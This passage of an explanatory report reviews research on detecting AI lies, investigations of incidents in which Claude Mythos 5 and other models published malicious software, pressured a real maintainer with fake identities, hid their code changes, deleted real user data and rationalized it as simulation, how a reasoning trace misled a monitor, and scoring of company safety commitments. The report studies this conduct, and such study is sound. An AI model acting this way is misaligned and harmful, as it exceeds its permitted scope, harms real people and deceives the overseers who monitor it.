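A large model can do well without finetuning. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it about its transcripts. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the prompt, and smaller models scored close to chance.

Every model did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suspect that a model playing a role avoids breaking character when someone addresses it directly. But some of the advantage probably comes from other differences between the prompts. The simplest direct question allowed only a single letter as an answer, while the third-person version let the model write out its reasons and give a score from 1 to 100. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, where models predicted their own behavior, asking instead about AI agents in general made almost no difference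 to accuracy.

### What the relabeling does to the results

GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the original labels, including 46% of the self-sycophancy labels. In the original sycophancy labels, any change of answer toward the user's view counted as a lie, although many of those changes were probably random, as some were in the hint experiments.

The new labels are better but still doubtful. One of the lead authors labeled 65 examples by hand, and GPT-5 agreed on 53 of them. If a fifth of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect lie detector would score only 0.80, because a fifth of the answers labeled as lies would be honest, and vice versa. Compared with that maximum, 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds of lie would be quite good.

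Random labeling errors can't be that common, though, because the detectors reached 0.95 on the kinds of lies they were trained on. If GPT-5 did mislabel many examples, its mistakes must have been consistent enough for a detector to learn. A consistent mistake about sycophancy might not recur in sandbagging, so part of the drop from 0.95 to 0.75 could come from a change in what the labels mean. Qwen3-235B's near-perfect score may also partly reflect that Qwen and GPT-5 classify transcripts in the same way.

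Other data labeled by contradiction have similar problems. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked a public dataset in which models give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. They had a model without refusal training review the answers marked as correct. It disputed them in 34% of the examples labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest. If the answer marked as correct is wrong, contradicting it doesn't show that the model lied.

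So the failure to transfer is believable, but the estimate of its exact size is unreliable. The finetuning result also comes from a weak family of models. Gemma 3 27B scores 10 on the capability index, compared with 14 for Llama-3.3-70B. Hopkins and colleagues also tried finetuning Qwen3-235B, but it already did so well that the results were inconclusive.

### Three explanations for the failure

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to its own decision process. In the starred-answer setting, the star pushes the model toward a choice, and the model then writes an explanation based on the content of the question. If no information passes between the two processes, the model can't detect that the star affected its choice.

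The explanation is then false, but it isn't a lie, because it doesn't contradict anything the model believes, and even a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag it. Unfaithful reasoning is a conflict between a statement and the *cause* of an answer, so finding it takes an experiment such as removing the star. If a bank asked its loan model "Did you lie about why you ranked this applicant last?", the model could honestly answer no even if the postcode had decided the ranking. An unfaithful explanation can also be a lie. If a model's trace mentions a leaked answer key and its visible answer then gives a made-up medical reason, the model had already mentioned the real cause when it wrote the false one.

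The researchers support this explanation by citing the advantage of third-person questions, which don't require introspection. This evidence is weak because the prompts also differed in format. Stronger evidence is that even detectors trained on unfaithful explanations missed some of them. But the labels were poor here too, as GPT-5 and the human annotator agreed on only seven of ten such cases.

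Another possibility is that some of the lies are reflexes, like the dog's whining that Smith and colleagues describe, and a model might agree with users in much the same way. Hopkins and colleagues cite the 46% of self-sycophancy labels that changed as support, but GPT-5 was instructed to ignore intent. The changes therefore show that the original labels were bad, but are little evidence of whether the remaining lies are reflexes. This explanation also doesn't account for the pattern of failures, because sycophancy transferred fairly well to its own variants while sandbagging was the hardest to catch.

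Finally, a new context may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, its later statements were sincere, and it would be wrong to label them lies because they contradict its other statements.

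This probably applies less to the factual and roleplay settings, which Hopkins and colleagues took from a benchmark called MASK. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini to stop roleplaying after a MASK prompt, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. That looks more like acting than a change of belief, although an actor isn't lying either. Hopkins and colleagues also argue that a detector might learn to spot a change of context, which would explain why training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. This argument is hard to follow, because the family's spokesperson is also a role, so a detector that spotted role changes should have worked on both.

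### Probes that read deception from activations

Probes might avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a model is willing or able to report. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on one small model, the score of a detector based on output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model more confidently hid what it knew, while a detector that used activations stayed near 0.95.

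Much of the recent work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B simple statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. The probe then scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic cases, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately failing a safety test. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary chats triggered an alarm. The researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defense, and noticed that it sometimes reacted to text that was only about deception.

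Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught in the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73%. The error didn't affect the AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold.

The larger problem is lies that come from training instead of a prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and to deny it. One kind believed that every user was female. It used feminine word endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning trace showed the hidden belief. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers:

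| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the kind Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the reasoning traces scored 0.82 on the trained-in lies. This score overstates how well the method works in general, because every lie in the test had a trace that revealed it.

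Broader training data may help a lot. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained a probe on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of scenarios and tested it on seven of the same kinds of trained-in lie. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. This is the best evidence against pessimism about probes, but it is weaker evidence of transfer the more the 28 families resemble the lies in the test.

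### A missing signal or the wrong direction

A probe can fail on a new kind of lie even if the activations contain a signal common to that kind and the kinds it was trained on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical claims. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. A single probe trained on all five kinds plus sycophantic lies did well on all of them, so a general signal exists, at least for these datasets. But this doesn't help someone facing an unfamiliar kind of lie, because they have no examples of it to train on.

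In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find the signal without such examples. They split the activations of a small Llama model into separate patterns and had a language model judge which ones seemed to represent deception in general. A detector using only those patterns closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on insider trading, but 25% on sandbagging.

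*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recommends building a probe for each threat instead of one universal detector. On ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the test results. A company could use this approach for the kinds of lies it anticipates, but it offers less protection against kinds nobody has thought of.

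Probes can also depend on writing style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that nearly perfect probe scores collapsed when the style changed, and recovered after training on varied styles. In *Rift* (2026), a probe transferred perfectly from one subject to another, but all the lies came from the same roleplay template and all the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The probe could have succeeded just by recognizing the template.

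Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, controlled for wording more strictly. They used a dataset where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Checking whether a reply denied knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. They then kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Three detectors based on the difference between playing deceptive and honest characters scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best of many random patterns. A detector based on the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions scored 0.79. It also worked on Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest replies followed different questions, so even the successful results could partly reflect differences between the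 questions.

### A competition between text and internals

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a lie-detection contest, compared many methods on the same data. In one track, teams could read the conversations, question the suspect model and use a small judge model. In the other, they could also access the suspect model's internals. In a retrospective, EleutherAI, a research group that entered both tracks, reports validation scores of 0.926 without internals and 0.945 with them. Its method for the second track was mostly its first method plus the suspect model's verdict on its own transcript. The team later tested five probes. Each did very well on some datasets but worse than guessing on at least one other, where it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

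The judge succeeded by using its own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. EleutherAI found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave all 120 the same reply, an apology for not knowing. The text contained no sign of which replies were false, yet three judge models scored 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted which replies were false even better, at about 0.82. Models learn from similar text, so a judge can guess which questions another model can answer. When the denials concerned the model itself and had no outside factual answer, the judges did no better than chance. Hidden goals, the main reason to want a lie detector, are in that category.

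In the track that allowed access to the model's internals, the entry that won on the contest's hidden test data also had the suspect model judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues calculate that an ordinary probe would have averaged 0.784 on the eight datasets they could use, placing fifth of about 30. So probes carry some information about unfamiliar lies, but far too little to tell whether a given statement is a lie.

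### From kinds of lie to levels of oversight

All of these failures occurred in tests that compare a model's statements with its beliefs. If a detector trained on factual lies fails on deliberate chess mistakes by the same model, it can't be assumed to work on reasoning traces, where a false statement may not conflict with any belief. It would need a separate test on those traces, with labels based on what caused the answer. Probes can't be used on a company's policy, which has no activations to read.

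The features learned from examples failed to transfer, but the procedure used to label the lies contains no learned features. It involves getting a statement in a neutral setting, getting another under pressure and comparing them. Someone could use it on a company's spokesperson as easily as on a chatbot, though a contradiction could still have an innocent explanation, such as the spokesperson having changed their mind.

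## Claude Mythos 5 and its claim to be in a simulation

During a cybersecurity exercise that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository where most Python programmers get their packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database. The model kept writing in its reasoning trace that the internet it was using was simulated.

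Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation, in which case its words and conduct were consistent but it was mistaken, or it may have used the claim as an excuse. A mistake was possible because the prompt said the model had no internet access, when a misconfigured test environment had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) tries to tell these possibilities apart by reading the trace, questioning the model at different points, rerunning it on edited transcripts and examining its activations.

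### The same evidence in and out of context

The exercise was a capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In a session of nearly 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 and had decided to upload the package by action 69.

Mythos 5 noticed signs that the internet was real. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and was not okay, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. The fifteen systems that later installed the package probably belonged to security companies that inspect new software, but Mythos 5 treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

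Anthropic showed the output of each action to separate instances of Mythos 5, one output at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original trace, the model clearly did so in only three cases, or about 1% of actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%. (Three is 1% of about 300, so Anthropic seems to have counted only some of the session's actions.)

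The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but the difference between 79% and 1% overstates its bias. The separate instances were answering a direct question, while the original model had to raise the subject itself. They also lacked the context in which the model was told it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to interpret the evidence differently. A fairer comparison would give the separate instances the original prompt but none of the model's earlier reasoning.

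Still, one sentence in a prompt shouldn't outweigh so many signs to the contrary. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, even when its plan led it to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which an exercise would be unlikely to involve. In five places it wrote that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. None of those steps was harmful in itself, so these statements are only weak evidence that it didn't care whether the environment was real.

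### Answers that changed with the question

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to the upload, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although by then it had seen far more evidence that the internet was real.

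The model's own summaries may have influenced these answers. When a session gets too long for a model to process, software replaces the earlier text with the model's summary of it, a step called *compaction*. Acknowledgments fell to almost nothing after the first compaction, then rose to about 40% after the second. The internet was real throughout, so the answers must have depended partly on how the text the model was reading described it.

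The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when it was promised that the question was a private note the operators would not read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. That may be right, but a promise of privacy could also suggest to the model that the questioner expects a confession. Researchers could check by asking privately about something the model has no reason to hide, such as whether its tools work properly. If the promise of privacy makes it express more doubt there as well, the effect has little to do with concealment.

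When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases, the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 2% or less when asked why it was proceeding.

Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. This doesn't quite follow, because the model may have had no settled belief, just as the model in Shkolnikov's guessing game had no secret number, and each answer could be a fresh guess. But fresh guesses should move in both directions, and when Mythos 5's estimate conflicted with its plan, it usually changed the estimate.

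### Replays with edited evidence

Questioning Mythos 5 still relies on what it says, but resampling, which restarts the model partway through a run, can show what it does when the evidence changes. Anthropic restarted it at action 58, when it was exploring the systems it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. The researchers edited the text just before each point to make the internet look more real or more fake, for example by adding real or fake certificate information, and let the model continue for five turns.

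At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays, and the evidence of a real system raised that share to 88%. But it acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in 74% to 89% of replays, and again the evidence had no clear effect. In one replay, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

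If the model attacked only because it believed that everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. It didn't, which is the best reason to doubt the explanation in the trace. However, the 88% includes replays where the model only hedged. When Anthropic asked the model at the end of the replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of the replays with added evidence of a real system and 10% of those without, a difference well within the margin of error. The added evidence may have changed what the model wrote much more than what it believed.

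The model's behavior did change when Anthropic made a blunter edit, adding one line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the model did respond to evidence that its target was real, but it seems to have needed near-certainty before it would stop, when even a moderate chance of harming strangers should have been enough.

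The model was also more likely to stop when a warning was recent. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also influenced how the model read new evidence. If so, it's a problem for anyone who relies on instructions at the start of a long task.

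The replays have their own weaknesses. They begin partway through a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue. In the longer ones, another Claude model simulates outside systems' responses, and a language model grades the results. Anthropic trusts the differences between conditions more than the exact rates, which is reasonable because a grader's errors tend to affect all conditions alike.

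### Signs of doubt in the activations

To avoid relying on the model's honesty, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), its tool for translating activations into text. It applied them to the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its trace. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA text indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the nearby trace did.

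A second tool, the *template lens*, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large collection of text. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Both results could mean the model had doubts it didn't write down.

These cases may have more innocent explanations. In one, Mythos 5 wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page and the NLA described a real one, but "real" may have meant only that the page loaded properly. NLAs also sometimes invent details, and a model can represent a possibility without believing it. The most useful comparison, which Anthropic does not report, would be the same exercise in an environment that really was simulated. If the NLAs also described that environment as real 19% of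 the time, the 44 cases would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

Some NLA output also hinted that the model was rationalizing. Anthropic looked at 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4%), at least three of five NLA runs produced text suggesting rationalization, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the NLA may just have described that argument.

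Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves and only weak evidence of a mismatch. It trusts the trace and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking is odd for this incident, since both depend on the model knowing and honestly reporting why it acted. The replays seem more informative, at least where they compare the model's actions under different conditions.

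### Why Anthropic withdrew its July explanation

In its first account, on July 30, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its evidence was that Claude regularly said so in its trace. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, before a fuller investigation.

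To conclude from the trace that the model attacked for the reason it wrote there, Anthropic had to assume that the model believed this explanation and that the belief caused the attack. The replays mainly undermine the second assumption, because the evidence changed what the model wrote but not how often it acted. It is less clear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, so calling the trace a lie would also go too far.

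Anthropic now attributes the incident to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The change matters for prevention because isolating the test environment would have stopped this attack but wouldn't remove a habit of reasoning that could appear in other work.

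Anthropic found milder forms of the habit in training. It used a classifier to find episodes where a model recognized a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. In only 0.5% did it argue that the situation wasn't real. Flagged episodes fell from 3.4% of the total early in training to 2.0% late in training, so Anthropic thinks its training environments probably don't reward biased reasoning directly. But the classifier could only detect arguments that appeared in the text, so the rate could also have fallen because the model wrote down fewer of its excuses.

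Anthropic did not find a definitive root cause. On a separate test of biased reasoning, its newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on that test, which may explain some of the newer models' improvement.

### How the trace misled a monitor

Mythos 5's explanation also misled one of Anthropic's offline monitors, which use a language model to review transcripts after the event, mainly for signs of sabotage. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the transcript, because it inferred from the reasoning trace that the environment was simulated and the activity was therefore permitted. Anthropic's investigators made much the same inference in July. When Anthropic removed the trace and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

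In OpenAI's tests, monitors usually did better with access to the trace. Anthropic saw the same thing in another incident, involving an unreleased research model. The monitor caught the harm only because the model had written about it in its trace. When given only the actions and results, the monitor flagged nothing. Hiding the trace from monitors would therefore solve one problem but make them more likely to miss harm in cases like this. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the trace and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

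Another option is to judge each action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has an automatic mode with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's transcript looked more like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic says its newer live monitors, built to detect escapes from test environments, reliably catch these behaviors.

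### Two models with different explanations

The research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. In its trace, the model read 31% of the evidence from this period as real, while separate instances read 66% that way. This gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, partly because the comparison covers only a period when the model was actively considering the question.

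The research model broke into several outside systems, then recognized a real company's name and stopped. This was probably luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It backed off every time when Anthropic first wrote into its trace that the environment was real, and never when Anthropic wrote that it was simulated. So the words in a trace can strongly affect what a model does next, even when biased reasoning produced them.

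Anthropic also asked this model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no in 225 of 300 cases, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Carrying on didn't strictly contradict its answer, which applied only to real targets, but that answer offers little protection if the model also decides which targets are real.

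The pressure to finish seems to have affected the model's behavior. In another set of replays, the instructions allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different explanation. Its task was to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application, but it came across a real company with almost the same name and downloaded and deleted user data there. When Anthropic questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model was authorized to access the system.

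In this case the stated reason does seem to have influenced the behavior. Opus 4.7 accessed the real company's system in about 69% of unedited replays. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, which makes sense because the model already accepted that the company was real. A banner prohibiting access lowered the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of that access was just reading data. A note from the operator lowered the rate to zero. But the model had barely examined its reason. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

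### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. This time the institute gave the models internet access deliberately, to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

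In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This might suggest that it knew the people were real, but a model that believed it was playing an attacker in an exercise could also try to fool simulated defenders.

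UK AISI said in August that the evidence was mixed and that it couldn't be certain what the agent had believed, a more cautious account than Anthropic's first one. It also noted that in some runs a configuration error had made the task look impossible within its intended scope. This probably encouraged the model to look elsewhere, but it behaved similarly in some runs where it had everything it needed.

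The institute published its replays in October in a blog post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026), and a longer technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). For the report, the researchers edited a compaction summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code. They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people the model was targeting. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

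In one branch of the experiment, Mythos 5 continued its task for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the outside world. In the other, the researchers asked it about the target. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Given all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section whose heading told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

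This looks worse than Anthropic's result, where one unambiguous line stopped the original plan. Placement may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, while the AISI clarifications were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps. A model could take that list as its current instructions. The setup is still realistic, because agents on long tasks often work from summaries they wrote themselves, and those summaries can preserve a bad plan.

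Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued attacks that they said would harm a real person. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and did was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

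These gaps differ from the failures of self-prediction that Blandfort and Pawar measured. Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the target and scope of the task, and Mythos 5 usually answered correctly after enough clarifications. A customer who asked similar questions would learn that the model can recognize a harmful act, but not whether it would commit one. The researchers suggest that alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this.

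### Bad arguments for a convenient conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable and so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of an artificial clock, although the year really was 2026.

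All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning that starts from the conclusion a model needs. Some of the one-sidedness could come from how they compiled the list of invalid arguments, which they drew from answers they had read. Because the maintainer was real, a bad argument that the maintainer was real would have been easier to overlook.

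Another experiment is less open to this objection. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of an attack and found that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. They then had Opus 5 judge the results of Mythos 5's actions without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 found that the new evidence pointed away from any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and toward a connection in only one. Anthropic had found a similar drift in the PyPI transcript when it asked about real-world harm. The two organizations shared findings while they worked, so their investigations weren't fully independent, but they used different transcripts.

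### Tests where the model's excuse is true

It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 would do the same in other situations, because researchers can't safely let models attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%.

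Anthropic ran a similar simulation and found severely harmful actions in 82% of Mythos 5's runs, 31% of Opus 5's and 33% of Mythos 5.1's. Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both tests, but the results for the newer Claude models differ greatly between the two. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and the program that ran its scenarios tried to provoke misbehavior. Neither set of figures is a good estimate of how often the models would attack someone in ordinary use.

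In every run where Anthropic counted a severe action by Mythos 5, the model wrote in its trace that either the whole environment or the people and bots in it were fake. This was correct, so the traces don't show whether the model was making an excuse or a sensible inference. The improvement in newer models is also hard to interpret, because they suspect an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its traces in the AISI scenarios. The newer models may be better behaved, or better at recognizing when researchers are checking their behavior.

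Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model writes that the test is simulated. Models sometimes make the same claim outside tests. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.76% in its internal deployment traffic. The recommendation seems right for Mythos 5, which kept attacking in the AISI replays after it had enough information to say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. It's less clear what to conclude about GPT-6 Astra, which correctly wrote in 89% of the simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated. Nobody has yet shown how it would behave in the same situation if it thought the results were real.

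## Scoring company promises from public evidence

Outsiders can't rerun a company's decisions as researchers reran Mythos 5, so they mostly have to rely on what the company publishes to check whether it keeps its promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for 16 companies that had made the same eight commitments to the US government.

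Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the voluntary White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

### From a promise to a score

The White House document is three pages long and doesn't specify what would count as keeping a commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on a phrase from the document. A company earned a point for an item if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the item described. It got zero if they didn't, or if the researchers found nothing relevant. News reports, leaks and outside analyses didn't count.

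In the fourth commitment, companies promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to include those systems in their existing bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. The researchers turned this into two items. Adobe had added its image generator to an existing program but hadn't created a new one, so it got one point out of two. Salesforce cites its bug bounty program as a way of keeping the promise, but it doesn't specify that the program covers AI systems, so it got nothing. Three companies earned both points, five earned one and eight earned none:

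average score = (3 × 100% + 5 × 50% + 8 × 0%) / 16 = 34.4%

This scoring seems too strict because the commitment offers the two actions as alternatives. Adobe did what it promised and still scored 50%. If either action were enough for full credit, the average score would be 50%.

Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls 76% substantial agreement, but companies earned about half of all the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a commitment to "protecting children".

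### Scores by commitment and by company

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Study societal risks, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find their flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
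| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The paper reports two averages for this commitment because its text gives Palantir no points, while its score tables give the company all three.

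The 92% is misleadingly high. Eight companies got the maximum score for marking audio and images because they don't make models that produce either. Cohere is one of them, and four of its 13 points came from this.

OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple had the lowest score, at 13%. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better.

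Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, seems to matter more than the date of signing. Its six members had the six highest scores. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the second group's average. Membership itself earned companies at most two of the 30 points, for sharing information, which explains only a small part of the gap between members (74%) and the rest (41%).

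### Evidence of compliance and compliance itself

The rubric measures whether a company has published evidence that it keeps a promise. A company with a strict program to stop employees from stealing model weights would score zero on that item if it kept the program secret to avoid helping thieves. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that it is fair to judge companies by what they disclose, because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies say they support transparency. Relying on companies' own publications also gives the companies control over their scores. At least one company met each of the three security items, which suggests to the researchers that the others could disclose more without becoming less secure.

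This is a good argument for more disclosure, since a thief learns little from hearing that a program against insider threats exists. But a score of zero still isn't evidence of a broken promise. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats because its safety framework indicates that it has such a program, but a statement that is so easy to publish is weak evidence that the program works.

A company can therefore score well by publishing a good document, even if it doesn't act on it. Most of the study's evidence is what companies say they do, much like models' answers to hypothetical dilemmas. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

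The scores reflect conduct most closely when a company promised to publish something. For example, a company that promised to report its model's limitations keeps that promise by publishing a description of them. But the promise may not have changed what the company did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers.

### Grades for nine companies in 2026

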